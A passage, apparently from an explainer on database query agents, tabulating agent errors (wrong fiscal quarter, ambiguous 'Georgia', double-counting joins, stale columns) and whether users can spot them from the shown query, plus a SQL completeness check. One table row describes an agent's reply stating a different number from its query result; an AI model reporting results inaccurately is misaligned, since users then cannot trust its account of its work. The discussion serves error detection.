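| It used the calendar quarter instead of the fiscal quarter | Yes, if the user knows when the fiscal year starts |
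| It chose the wrong Georgia | Only if the display gives a description as well as an identifier |
| A join counts some orders twice | Only if the user knows that an order can have several parcels |
| The table also contains "Norvik AS" | No, the user would have to search the stored names |
| The `location` column is out of date | No |
| The reply gives a different number from the result | No, the user needs the returned rows too |

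A query shows what the agent looked up, so a user can compare it with what they meant to ask. It doesn't show whether the data mean what their names suggest. A status line or a list of legal values wouldn't show this either, since 2 is a usable result and "Texas" is a legal value.

Someone who maintains the database would probably spot the problem at once. An agent could also find it by checking how much of the column has data before using it:

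```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), COUNT(location) FROM sites;
```

The first number covers all the rows, and the second only those with a recorded location. If the second is much smaller, a count based on `location` will leave out most of the sites.
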